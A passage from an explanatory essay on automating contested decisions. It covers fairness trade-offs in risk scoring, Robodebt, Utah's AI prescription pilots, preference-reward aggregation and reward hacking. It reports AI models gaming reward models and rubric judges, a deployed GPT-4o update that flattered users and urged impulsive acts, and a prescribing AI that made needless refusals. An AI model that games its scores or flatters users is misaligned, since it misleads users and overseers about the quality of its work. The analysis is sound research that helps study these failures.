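The identity follows from counting people. The tool correctly flags a share *p* × (1 − FNR) of the whole group. Multiplying that by (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV gives the share wrongly flagged. Dividing by 1 − *p*, the share who don't reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

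Suppose a tool is right about 70% of the people it labels high risk and misses 30% of reoffenders, in two groups of 1,000 people with base rates of 50% and 20%:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders labeled high risk | 350 | 140 |
| Non-reoffenders labeled high risk | 150 | 60 |
| Correct share of high-risk labels | 350 ÷ 500 = 70% | 140 ÷ 200 = 70% |
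| Share of reoffenders missed | 150 ÷ 500 = 30% | 60 ÷ 200 = 30% |
| **False positive rate** | **150 ÷ 500 = 30%** | **60 ÷ 800 = 7.5%** |

A high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups, but a person who would not have reoffended is four times as likely to receive one if they belong to the group with the higher base rate.

A designer could equalize the false positive rates only by making the labels less reliable in the second group or missing more reoffenders in the first. If the designer raised the rate to 30% in the second group and the tool still missed 30% of reoffenders, it would wrongly label 240 people instead of 60, and only 140 of its 380 labels, or 37%, would be correct. If the designer instead lowered the rate to 7.5% in the first group and kept 70% of the labels correct, the tool would miss 82.5% of that group's reoffenders.

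Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result that needs no cutoff between high and low risk. Scores are calibrated if a given score implies the same chance of reoffending in either group. Unless the two groups reoffend at the same rate or prediction is perfect, average calibrated scores must differ between the groups' reoffenders, between their non-reoffenders, or both.

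Better prediction narrows the gap even when it is imperfect. If the tool in the example were right about 95% of its high-risk labels and missed 5% of reoffenders, the false positive rates would fall to 5% and 1.25%. The two sides would still disagree in principle, but their disagreement would affect far fewer people.

The dispute over COMPAS largely meets the test for contested criteria, because people can accept the same figures and still disagree about which ones should be equal across groups. A judge may want a given score to indicate the same likelihood of reoffending whatever group the defendant belongs to. A defendant who would not have reoffended may care more about having the same chance as anyone else of not being wrongly labelled high risk. Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. Part of the disagreement could still be factual, since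 recorded reoffending depends on whom the police arrest as well as on who commits crimes.

The practical effect depends on how courts use the score. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives high-risk defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. If the penalties were 36 and 12 months, non-reoffenders in the first group of the example would serve 5.4 months longer on average than those in the second (the 24-month difference in penalties multiplied by the 22.5-point gap in false positive rates).

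The cutoff is also contested. ProPublica used a score of 4, while some critics preferred 7. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and 15 times as bad as wrongly labeling someone high-risk. Under the formula for blocking card payments, the lower estimate would justify a high-risk label above a 28% chance of reoffending, and the higher estimate would justify one above about 6%.

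A jurisdiction that wants to use risk scores can choose a measure of fairness and a cutoff without resolving any of this. If it makes no deliberate choice, the tool it buys will still favor one measure over the other. Risk scoring is weaker evidence for full automation, because the scores usually inform a judge's decision. Statutes in Pennsylvania and Virginia, for example, allow such tools in sentencing, provided the sentence stays within accepted guidelines.

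### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, failed even though the government had authority to set rules. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and relied on income averaging, which spread a person's annual earnings evenly over the year. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then had no income and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging would assign A$1,000 to every fortnight, so the student would appear to have hidden income while on benefits and to owe money.

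The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The New Daily (2023) reports that it wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. Heavy public criticism had begun by the end of 2016, but the scheme continued for another three years. The Federal Court ruled it unlawful in 2019. In 2020 the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement and canceled all debts that relied on averaging, and Prime Minister Scott Morrison apologized. The Independent reports that the government later agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

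The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, reported on July 7, 2023, and made 57 recommendations. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the commission's central finding was that the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the income rules in the Social Security Act. In the report's preface, reproduced in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commissioner called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology".

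These were mostly legal and factual errors. The law already specified how to calculate a person's income, and the scheme used another method that gave wrong answers. Someone who wanted to recover every dollar of overpaid benefits and someone who wanted to forgive small debts could agree that the student owed nothing. Robodebt is therefore poor evidence that contested criteria prevent automation.

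Even a lawful scheme would have involved some contested choices, such as how small a debt is worth pursuing and whether claimants must prove what they earned years earlier. The royal commission touched on these choices when it wrote that people can adopt "different mindsets" about welfare (quoted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). One recognizes that many citizens will need support at some point in their lives.

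### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah has begun to transfer authority over some prescriptions to AI in stages. State and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived those requirements and that the Food and Drug Administration signaled it would not intervene.

The state launched a pilot with the company Doctronic in January 2026. Doctronic's AI questions patients about side effects, other medicines and changes in their health, then decides whether to renew a prescription that a clinician has already written. In October Utah added a second pilot, in which the company Nolla Health's AI writes first prescriptions for acne creams and similar treatments. The stages come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial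 Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) and, for Nolla, from Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*:

| Doctor's role | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each case before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 prescriptions |
| Reviews each case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th prescription |
| Reviews a sample afterwards | 5–10% of renewals each month | A sample |

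The task becomes fully automated once doctors review cases only afterwards. Nolla remains answerable throughout. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids the company from disclaiming liability for harm that its AI's outputs cause.

Officials made this possible largely by excluding the cases on which doctors would be most likely to disagree. Doctronic's AI can renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, but it cannot start or change a treatment. The list excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory tests. Clinical experts recommended further exclusions before the launch, and complicated cases go to a doctor. Nolla's pilot covers only mild to moderate acne. As in the release example, only some cases are disputed, and Utah's exclusions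 keep many of those from reaching the AI.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months, which suggest that doctors mostly accept the AI's decisions. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It declined to renew the other 28%, and doctors thought it "overly cautious" in 31% of these. Per 1,000 requests, that is about 65 renewals that the first doctor to review them did not approve and 87 refusals that seemed needless. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, so the state has started an independent review. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first stage.

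Doctronic can tune its system to approve more requests. That would reduce needless refusals but probably let through more renewals that a doctor would have questioned, so somebody has to decide how to weigh a missed dose against a harmful one.

Utah's doctors and officials have argued about something similar. On April 20 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the launch and held that every refill requires clinical reassessment. The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal and that the board's role was advisory.

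Critics also wanted Doctronic to consult each patient's full health record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledged that records could reveal problems a patient might not mention, such as new kidney disease. But it cited an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and argued that a strict requirement could exclude the people the pilot might help most. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or see a doctor online, but let them decline both.

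The office also made concessions. It proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list and requiring extra screening for patients on blood thinners. It also wanted Doctronic to delete a clause that denied liability for malpractice. The state has since formed a joint working group with the board. In Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*, the office's director, Zach Boyd, said its parent department "draws and redraws those lines all the time".

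### Whether a fixed rule ends the dispute

A powerful body can impose a rule without persuading anyone that it is right. Utah's licensing board did not withdraw its objections when the state overruled it, and people have disputed the value of a statistical life for decades. Opponents can keep fighting a rule in elections, courts and the press until they win, so a rule that seems settled may last only as long as the people who wrote it stay in power.

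This objection implies that people will have to keep revising rules, but not that they will have to decide individual cases. A new administration can change the value assigned to a child's life, and software can apply the new figure the next day. The objection is stronger where the losing side can block each decision or has a legal right to human review, and where new kinds of cases keep arising that the rule-makers did not foresee. If a rule has many exceptions, people may still have to do most of the contested work.

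Defenders of fixed rules can add that human discretion also imposes somebody's criteria on people who reject them. Utah's memorandum notes that a covering clinician often approves refills from a queue with limited review of the patient's recent tests. That clinician has made a tradeoff between safety and convenience, perhaps without thinking about it. Chouldechova's identity likewise applies to anyone who sorts defendants into high and low risk, including a judge. If a judge's high-risk labels are equally reliable for two groups with different base rates, the judge's error rates must differ between the groups. Few judges record a label for every defendant, so these error rates are hard to check.

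A written rule gives its opponents something definite to attack. Economists could criticize the doubled value for children because the commission had published it, whereas an official who quietly gave children's deaths more weight might never have had to defend it. But rules are visible only if somebody discloses them. LSJ reports that the Robodebt proposal that went to the Australian cabinet did not mention income averaging or the legal obstacles to using it.

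Human discretion also keeps any one view of a disputed question from deciding every case. If ten dispatchers disagree about how much priority rural patients should get, a village will sometimes get an ambulance quickly and sometimes wait. That is inconsistent and arguably unfair, but software that gives the village's patients too little weight will do so on every call.

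## Can one reward stand for people who disagree?

Suppose a developer asks ten ambulance dispatchers which of two plans for stationing crews is better, and six choose the plan that favors the town. The other four may have misread the map, or they may have read it correctly and care more about the villages.

The four views differ on whether disagreement is noise around a right answer or a dispute about the goal itself. If it is noise, more data will reveal the answer, and contested work is merely expensive to automate. If the goal itself is disputed, more data will only measure the split more precisely, and someone still has to decide how to choose between the two sides. The usual way of training on people's preferences assumes that disagreement is noise.

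### How developers turn choices into a reward

Most preference rewards rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a reward, *r*, and uses the rewards to predict how often a person will choose answer A over answer B:

*P(A over B) = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B))*

If the rewards are equal, the person chooses A half the time. If A's reward is 1 point higher, the person chooses A 73% of the time, and if it is 3 points higher, 95%. Developers collect many choices and adjust the rewards until the formula makes those choices as probable as possible. With a single pair of answers, the best fit is:

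*r(A) − r(B) = ln(share choosing A ÷ share choosing B)*

The formula suits one person whose choices vary. Someone tasting two similar coffees might pick A six times out of ten because A is slightly better but the difference is hard to taste. But developers pool many people's choices and fit the formula as though one person had made them all. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this imaginary person a "mythical user". Under that assumption, a 60/40 split means A is slightly better for everyone and the people who chose B made a mistake.

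The split can have a very different cause. In the following example, utility is a number for how much a person values an option, and everyone votes for the option they prefer:

| | Utility of A | Utility of B | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of people | 1 | 0.9 | A |
| 40% of people | 0 | 1 | B |
| **Average** | **0.60** | **0.94** | |

The fitted reward is higher for A than for B by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41, and collecting a million more votes would not change that gap. A model that maximizes the reward will therefore always give A, even though B is worth about 1.57 times as much to people on average (0.94 ÷ 0.60).

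Counting these votes differently would not solve the problem. Suppose instead that the 60% valued A at 1 and B at 0, and the 40% valued A at 0.9 and B at 1. The votes would be identical, but A would now average 0.96 and B only 0.40. A method that uses only the votes must give the same answer for both populations, so it will be wrong about one of them.

The example depends on people always voting for the option they prefer, even when they prefer it only slightly. If people with slight preferences vote inconsistently, the result can reverse. Suppose each person follows their own Bradley-Terry formula, with rewards equal to five times their utilities. People in the larger group then choose A only 62% of the time, because they barely care, while people in the smaller group choose B 99% of the time. Option A gets 38% of all votes, so the fitted reward favors B. This inconsistency is useful because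 it shows how strongly each person feels.

Average utility is also a debatable standard. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give a technical argument for it. A person's choices reveal only the differences between their rewards, so adding 10 to all of that person's rewards would change none of their choices. But it could change who counts as worst off, so a rule that favors the worst-off person has no definite answer. A weighted sum of everyone's rewards ranks the options in the same order whatever constants are added. Shirali and colleagues prefer equal weights because counting some people for more would need a strong justification. In the release example, the customers' advocate believes such a justification exists, and the technical argument does not settle whether a customer's harm should count three times.

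### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who is choosing, what instructions they received or what mood they are in. In the paper's hypothetical example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' choices. Most of the customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which saves the majority a little time but may deprive poorer students of information they need to afford college.

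Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with enough data, the fitted reward ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by its average chance of winning a comparison with another answer. This ranking matches the ranking by average utility if people's utilities vary randomly around the average in the same way for every answer. The Pell Grant breaks that condition because it matters a great deal to some people and little to others.

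An answer can win a Borda count without being anyone's strong favorite. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one third of people love long summaries, one third love short ones, and one third slightly prefer a medium length:

| | Long | Medium | Short |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Second third | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Final third | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | **1.33** | **1** | **1.33** |

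Medium summaries have the lowest average, but they win about 50.3% of their comparisons with each of the other lengths, so a model trained on the choices will rank them highest.

A Borda count also depends on which answers people compare. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, raising one answer's share of the comparisons from 2% to 4% reverses the order of two others. They found a similar effect in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The Borda count put the third of four responses first, although it was each political group's second or third choice. A modest change in the mix of comparisons produced a different winner. Because Shirali and colleagues selected this question, the result shows that the effect can occur with real opinions, but not how often it does.

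Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a Borda count gives voters a reason to misreport their preferences. For example, an annotator who understands the rule and wants A to win could mark A's closest rival as the loser in every comparison, even against answers the annotator thinks are worse.

### How much average utility a method can lose

Gölz and colleagues calculate how bad the loss can get. They define the distortion of a training method as the best average utility any model could achieve, divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the population where this ratio is largest. Distortion is therefore an upper limit on the ratio across all populations, unlike the 1.57 in the 60/40 example, which describes only one.

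The calculation assumes that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that the number of comparisons is unlimited, and that each person's choices follow their own Bradley-Terry formula, with their utilities multiplied by a number, β. People with a higher β choose more consistently.

Even under these assumptions, votes understate strong preferences. At a β of 5, a person picks the better of two answers 62% of the time when the answers' utilities differ by 0.1, and 99% of the time when they differ by 1. The second preference is ten times as strong but moves the vote only about four times as far from an even split.

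This can hide the best answer completely. Suppose 20% of people value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the other 80% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. At a β of 5, every answer wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, so nobody could tell from the votes that the special answer has an average utility of 0.20, against 0.08 for each of the others.

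Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

*(β ÷ 2) × (1 + e^−β) ÷ (1 − e^−β)*

This is about 2.5 when β is 5, and close to β ÷ 2 when β is large. The table gives approximate results for large β. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard method of fitting a reward and training on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the choices without a separate reward model and has the same distortion in this analysis.

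| Method | Model may give any answer | Model must stay close to its original behavior |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | Between β and β² ÷ 4 | Can grow exponentially with β, or have no limit at all |
| Nash Learning from Human Feedback | β ÷ 2 | β ÷ 2 |
| Best guarantee from one comparison per person | β ÷ 2 | β ÷ 2 |

The right-hand column is closer to practice, because developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its starting point. RLHF can do badly under such a limit. If people rarely compare A and B directly and mostly compare them with a third answer, C, the fitted rewards will match the common comparisons well but may put A and B in the wrong order. This does great harm only if the model's original behavior makes C almost impossible, because training then has to choose between A and B. The exponential result relies on a large mismatch between the answers people compare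 and the answers the model tends to give, and nobody has established how bad RLHF can be without one. The distortion has no limit when the choices of the two answers in each comparison are correlated.

Nash Learning, which other researchers had proposed earlier, skips fitting a reward and looks for a mix of answers that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other mix the model could give. This achieves the best possible guarantee in both columns, but it cannot recover how strongly people feel if their votes don't show it. When everyone votes for their favorite in the 60/40 example, A beats B, so Nash Learning chooses A too.

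Typical losses may be much smaller than these worst cases. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) simulated a population with AI personas modeled on real people. Standard RLHF disagreed with the population's average preferences 12% of the time. Their method, which fits the direction of people's choices and ignores the size of the margin, cut this to 8%. They prove that it recovers the right order if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, but many contested decisions lack that symmetry. With the redesigned road junction, for example, the only people with strong feelings may be the residents who get the extra noise.

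### What Arrow's theorem does and does not imply

Three members of a hospital board are choosing between a ward, a scanner and a clinic. The first ranks them in that order. The second prefers the scanner, then the clinic, then the ward, and the third prefers the clinic, then the ward, then the scanner. Two of the three prefer the ward to the scanner, two prefer the scanner to the clinic, and two prefer the clinic to the ward. Majority voting therefore gives the board no consistent ranking.

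The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty is general. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking and also meet these conditions:

- If everyone prefers X to Y, the group ranks X above Y.
- The group's order of X and Y depends only on how each person orders X and Y.
- No single person's ranking always prevails.

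A Borda count violates the condition that the order of two answers should depend only on how people rank those two, so changing how often people see a third answer can reverse their order.

The theorem covers rules that use only rankings, so it does not rule out adding up strengths of preference, provided that someone can measure and compare them. It does not apply to a choice between two options, where majority voting meets all the conditions. Majority voting can also work with more options when people's rankings share a pattern, such as when everyone has an ideal speed limit and likes other limits less the further they are from it.

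The theorem also gives no reason to leave the decision to the hospital board rather than a machine, because the board faces the same cycle whether its members vote by hand or a program counts their preferences. But it does undermine the claim that a reward simply captures what a group wants, since reasonable rules for combining preferences can give different results for the same people.

### How much of the disagreement is noise

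Asking people the same question twice helps separate the two explanations. If 40% of annotators choose B on Monday and the same people choose it again on Thursday, their preferences probably differ from the majority's. If a different 40% choose B on Thursday, the two answers are probably close in quality and the choices noisy. Most preference datasets don't allow this comparison because they record each person's choice only once.

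In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) used two datasets. In one of them, PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot answers, they found 44 cases in which a person had rated an identical exchange more than once and given scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They attributed 25 of these to people having no real opinion, 14 to opinions formed on the spot, four to measurement faults, and only one to a genuine but unsettled view. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Because the 44 cases include only large differences in ratings, they cannot show how often people change their minds.

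For the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026, *PLURIHARMS*). Some requests were rewordings of others, and Ghafouri and colleagues found that people's ratings of equivalent requests differed by more than 15 points in 29% of 281 comparisons. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and a reworded version 0.

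These inconsistencies did not cancel out. The less consistent half of the annotators rated requests as 13 points less harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The scale could explain part of this, because someone who rates nearly everything at 95 has little room to be inconsistent.

Weak preferences seem to be less stable than strong ones. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their choices between pairs of answers after three days. They were less consistent when they had called one answer "slightly better" than when they had called it "much better". The sample is very small, but the result fits the assumption that slight preferences produce unsteady votes, which helped option B in the modified 60/40 example.

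Some evidence that experts and crowdworkers have different standards is weaker than it looks. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared their choices, with two experts and two crowdworkers judging every pair of answers. On 2,885 pairs, the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers, but the groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Across the whole dataset, however, two experts judging the same pair disagreed half the time, so some of the agreement must be luck. If all four people shared one standard and each picked the better answer 80% of the time, with no ties, the groups would still choose opposite winners on about 11% of the pairs where each group agreed internally, which is more than the 9.2% observed.

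In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 20 Malaysians questions with three answers each and asked which answers were acceptable. Three people judged each of the 107 questions, and for 79% of the questions, a majority accepted at least two of the answers. The researchers conclude that picking one winner discards valid alternatives. For instance, when asked for the year of Malaysia's independence, people could defend either 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia formed. But participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, a majority would still have accepted two or more answers for about 80% of the questions. The study is good evidence that people often accept several answers, but the 79% figure does not show that they apply different standards.

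Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, offer more direct evidence. They studied 20,148 social media posts. Three people had labeled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and marked the words that led them to that label. The annotators disagreed on 950 of the test posts, and in 42.6% of those they disagreed only over whether the post was hateful or offensive. When two people gave such a post different labels, they had usually marked many of the same words, and some had marked exactly the same ones. They had apparently noticed the same evidence but had different thresholds for calling a post hateful. With only three labels per post, the researchers could not rule out carelessness. They also suggest replacing the labels with a graduated scale of harm, which might remove some of the disagreement.

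Li and colleagues found that differences between people were systematic but hard to predict from their backgrounds. Demographic and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variation in harm ratings, or 7% when the model allowed for combinations of traits. Features of the requests explained 27%. Some of the remaining variation may reflect differences in values rather than noise, because two people of the same age, education and politics can have different values.

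Both explanations are therefore partly right, but these studies don't show how much of the disagreement each accounts for. None of them used the test for contested criteria, in which people assume the same facts and choose again. They mostly concern snap judgments about chatbots and social media. Members of a hospital board who have argued about a ward for six months probably have firmer opinions than someone rating a greeting, so noise may explain less of their disagreement.

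### When each person can have a separate answer

The conflict in the 60/40 example disappears if the 60% can have A and the 40% can have B. Everyone then gets their favorite, and average utility rises to 1.00. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to do this by inferring hidden characteristics of each user and adjusting the reward to fit. Li and colleagues found that personalization also made predictions of people's harm ratings significantly more accurate.

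Inferring each client's preferences from their behavior suits much professional work. One investor wants a cautious portfolio and another wants a risky one, and an adviser can serve both. Letting clients set the weights in a rubric solves the problem in the same way, except that the clients choose the weights themselves.

Personalization should still have limits. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which presents a dataset for learning diverse preferences, does not recommend that models adapt to every preference they can represent. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) that a system that agrees with each user in turn hides disagreement instead of representing it. If a town's residents each discussed a planned dam with such a system, they could all come away thinking that their own position was the reasonable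 one.

Personalization cannot settle the dispute over the dam, because the valley will either flood or stay dry for both the farmers who live there and the city that wants the electricity. Nor can a judge give a defendant one sentence to satisfy the victim and another to satisfy the defendant's family. Product releases can sometimes be personalized. If a failure would harm only the people who use the new version, the company can offer it to customers who accept the risk and keep the old version for everyone else. But customers cannot individually opt out of a system that controls a power grid.

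### When one decision binds everyone

Research on representing diverse preferences has mostly addressed problems other than how to make one decision when people disagree. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) reviews 70 works and describes three aims: presenting the range of views people hold, answering faithfully from a specified point of view, and giving each answer as often as a population would. All three could help people discuss the dam, but none is a way to decide whether to approve it. For example, a system that matched a population split 60/40 in favor would approve the dam in 60% of its answers and reject it in the rest. Wu and Bodhwani accept that combining preferences into one target can be useful when a system has to choose an action.

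Training a separate reward for each group at least preserves the information that pooling destroys. Developers have to record who made each choice, because Shirali and colleagues show that anonymous comparisons are not enough to recover the average reward. Knowing only that two choices came from the same person allows a better approximation. Separate rewards can also reveal errors that cancel out in the total. In Wu and Bodhwani's illustration, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group prefer an option. A model that reverses the two figures matches the overall 50% but is badly wrong about both groups. Even if the rewards for the city and the farmers are accurate, someone still has to weight them to reach a decision.

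A reward model can also learn a spread of possible rewards for each answer instead of a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on a dataset in which some people had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They tested the reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of the prompts. A model that learned a spread, and scored each answer by the low end of that spread, did so for 13%. Its accuracy at recognizing helpful answers fell from 68% to 66%.

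Measuring how much people disagree requires more than their choices between pairs of answers. A standard Bradley-Terry model represents disagreement only as a smaller gap between two rewards, so it cannot distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that choices alone cannot determine both the average reward and its spread across people, but that adding two labels, one for whether an answer clears a low bar and one for whether it clears a high bar, is sufficient. In their experiments, other AI models helped supply these labels, so the measured disagreement may partly reflect those models' standards.

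Judging options by the pessimistic end is also a way of weighting people. It picks B in the 60/40 example because nobody values B below 0.9, while some people value A at 0. Applied to the dam, it could give a veto to any family that would lose its home. Some people would consider that basic fairness, but others would object that a city could then never build anything.

Voting rules have the same difficulty. For the hospital board's cycle, Nash Learning would assign equal probability to the ward, the scanner and the clinic. Mixing answers is harmless in a chatbot that handles millions of conversations, but few boards would let a lottery decide what to build. In the 60/40 example, a majority vote selects A, while maximizing average utility selects B. Software could apply either rule to every dam in the country, but the 60% have a reason to insist on majority voting and the 40% on average utility.

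## Does training on judged rewards improve the work or only the score?

Once a developer has decided whose preferences to count and how to combine them, training pushes the model to score as highly as it can on the combined measure. Sometimes the score rises but the work doesn't improve, which researchers call reward hacking. A student whose teacher gives longer essays higher marks can learn to pad, and a model has more chances to learn such habits because it gets far more scored attempts than a student.

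A bad answer can fool a judge, but experiments have found reward hacking under verifiable rewards, such as test suites, as well as under preference and rubric rewards. For contested work, the type of reward matters less than whether people can agree afterwards that the score was wrong.

### A preference reward pushed too far

To detect hacking, researchers need to know how good an answer is as well as how it scored, and asking people about every answer is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used a large reward model, and treated its ratings, the "gold" score, as the truth. The study used this gold model to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those picks. It then optimized a language model's answers for the proxy's score and measured how the gold score changed.

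The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy's score kept rising. In the simplest version of the experiment, called best-of-n, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favorite. The gold score then follows a short formula:

*gold score = d × (α − β × d)*

Here *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual behavior. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. α describes how much the proxy helps at first, and β describes how quickly its errors offset that benefit. For reinforcement learning, the last *d* becomes log *d*, but the curve still rises and then falls.

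In best-of-n the gold score peaks when *d* equals α ÷ 2β. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, for example, the results would be:

| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Searching through 400 times as many answers makes the chosen one worse, because the search increasingly finds answers whose proxy scores are too high. Gao and colleagues chose their formula for this effect using searches of up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it on searches of up to 60,000.

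Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores. The usual penalty for moving away from the model's original behavior had only the same effect as stopping the training early, although this result may depend on the experiment's settings.

Collecting more comparisons raises the achievable improvement slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that it grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would raise it by only about 41%. Their formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons and a gold model of 70 billion parameters.

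In both studies a single model supplied the gold score, so there was no disagreement about what counted as a good answer. An imperfect copy of one fixed standard is therefore enough for hacking to occur, even without contested criteria.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

OpenAI ran into a similar problem with real users in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

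The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company believed that this and several other changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery. This early assessment did not measure how much each change contributed.

Before the launch, the automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and it chose to trust the users' reactions over the testers' impressions. It later described this as "the wrong call" and promised to block future launches over such concerns even when the measurements looked good.

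The users' ratings probably did reflect how much people liked the answers when they read them. OpenAI overruled the ratings using another standard, its published description of how its models should behave, which discourages flattery. Few people would defend a chatbot that encourages a rash decision, so nearly everyone could agree that the score was wrong in that respect. They would agree less about how warm or blunt a chatbot should be. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, conceded that with 500 million weekly users "a single default can't capture every preference".

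### Rubrics with weak and strong judges

A rubric might be harder to hack than a thumbs-up, because it lists what a good answer must contain. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this on medical and scientific questions. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with rubric rewards from one of two judge models. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% of the criteria in each field.

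Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met. They calculated what share of these new credits, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of what the model was learning to get credit for was missing from its answers. The true share could be higher, because a credit counted as wrong only if the whole panel rejected it. In medicine, the share of wrong credits rose in the same way for larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

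The false credits fell into three groups of similar size. In the first, the answer met only part of a criterion that asked for several things. In the second, the judge inferred a statement that the answer never made. In the third, the judge accepted a related idea in place of the right one. The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these errors, but in nearly the same proportions.

Results on HealthBench, the test of clinical conversations, suggest that the false credits reflected a real loss of quality. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended.

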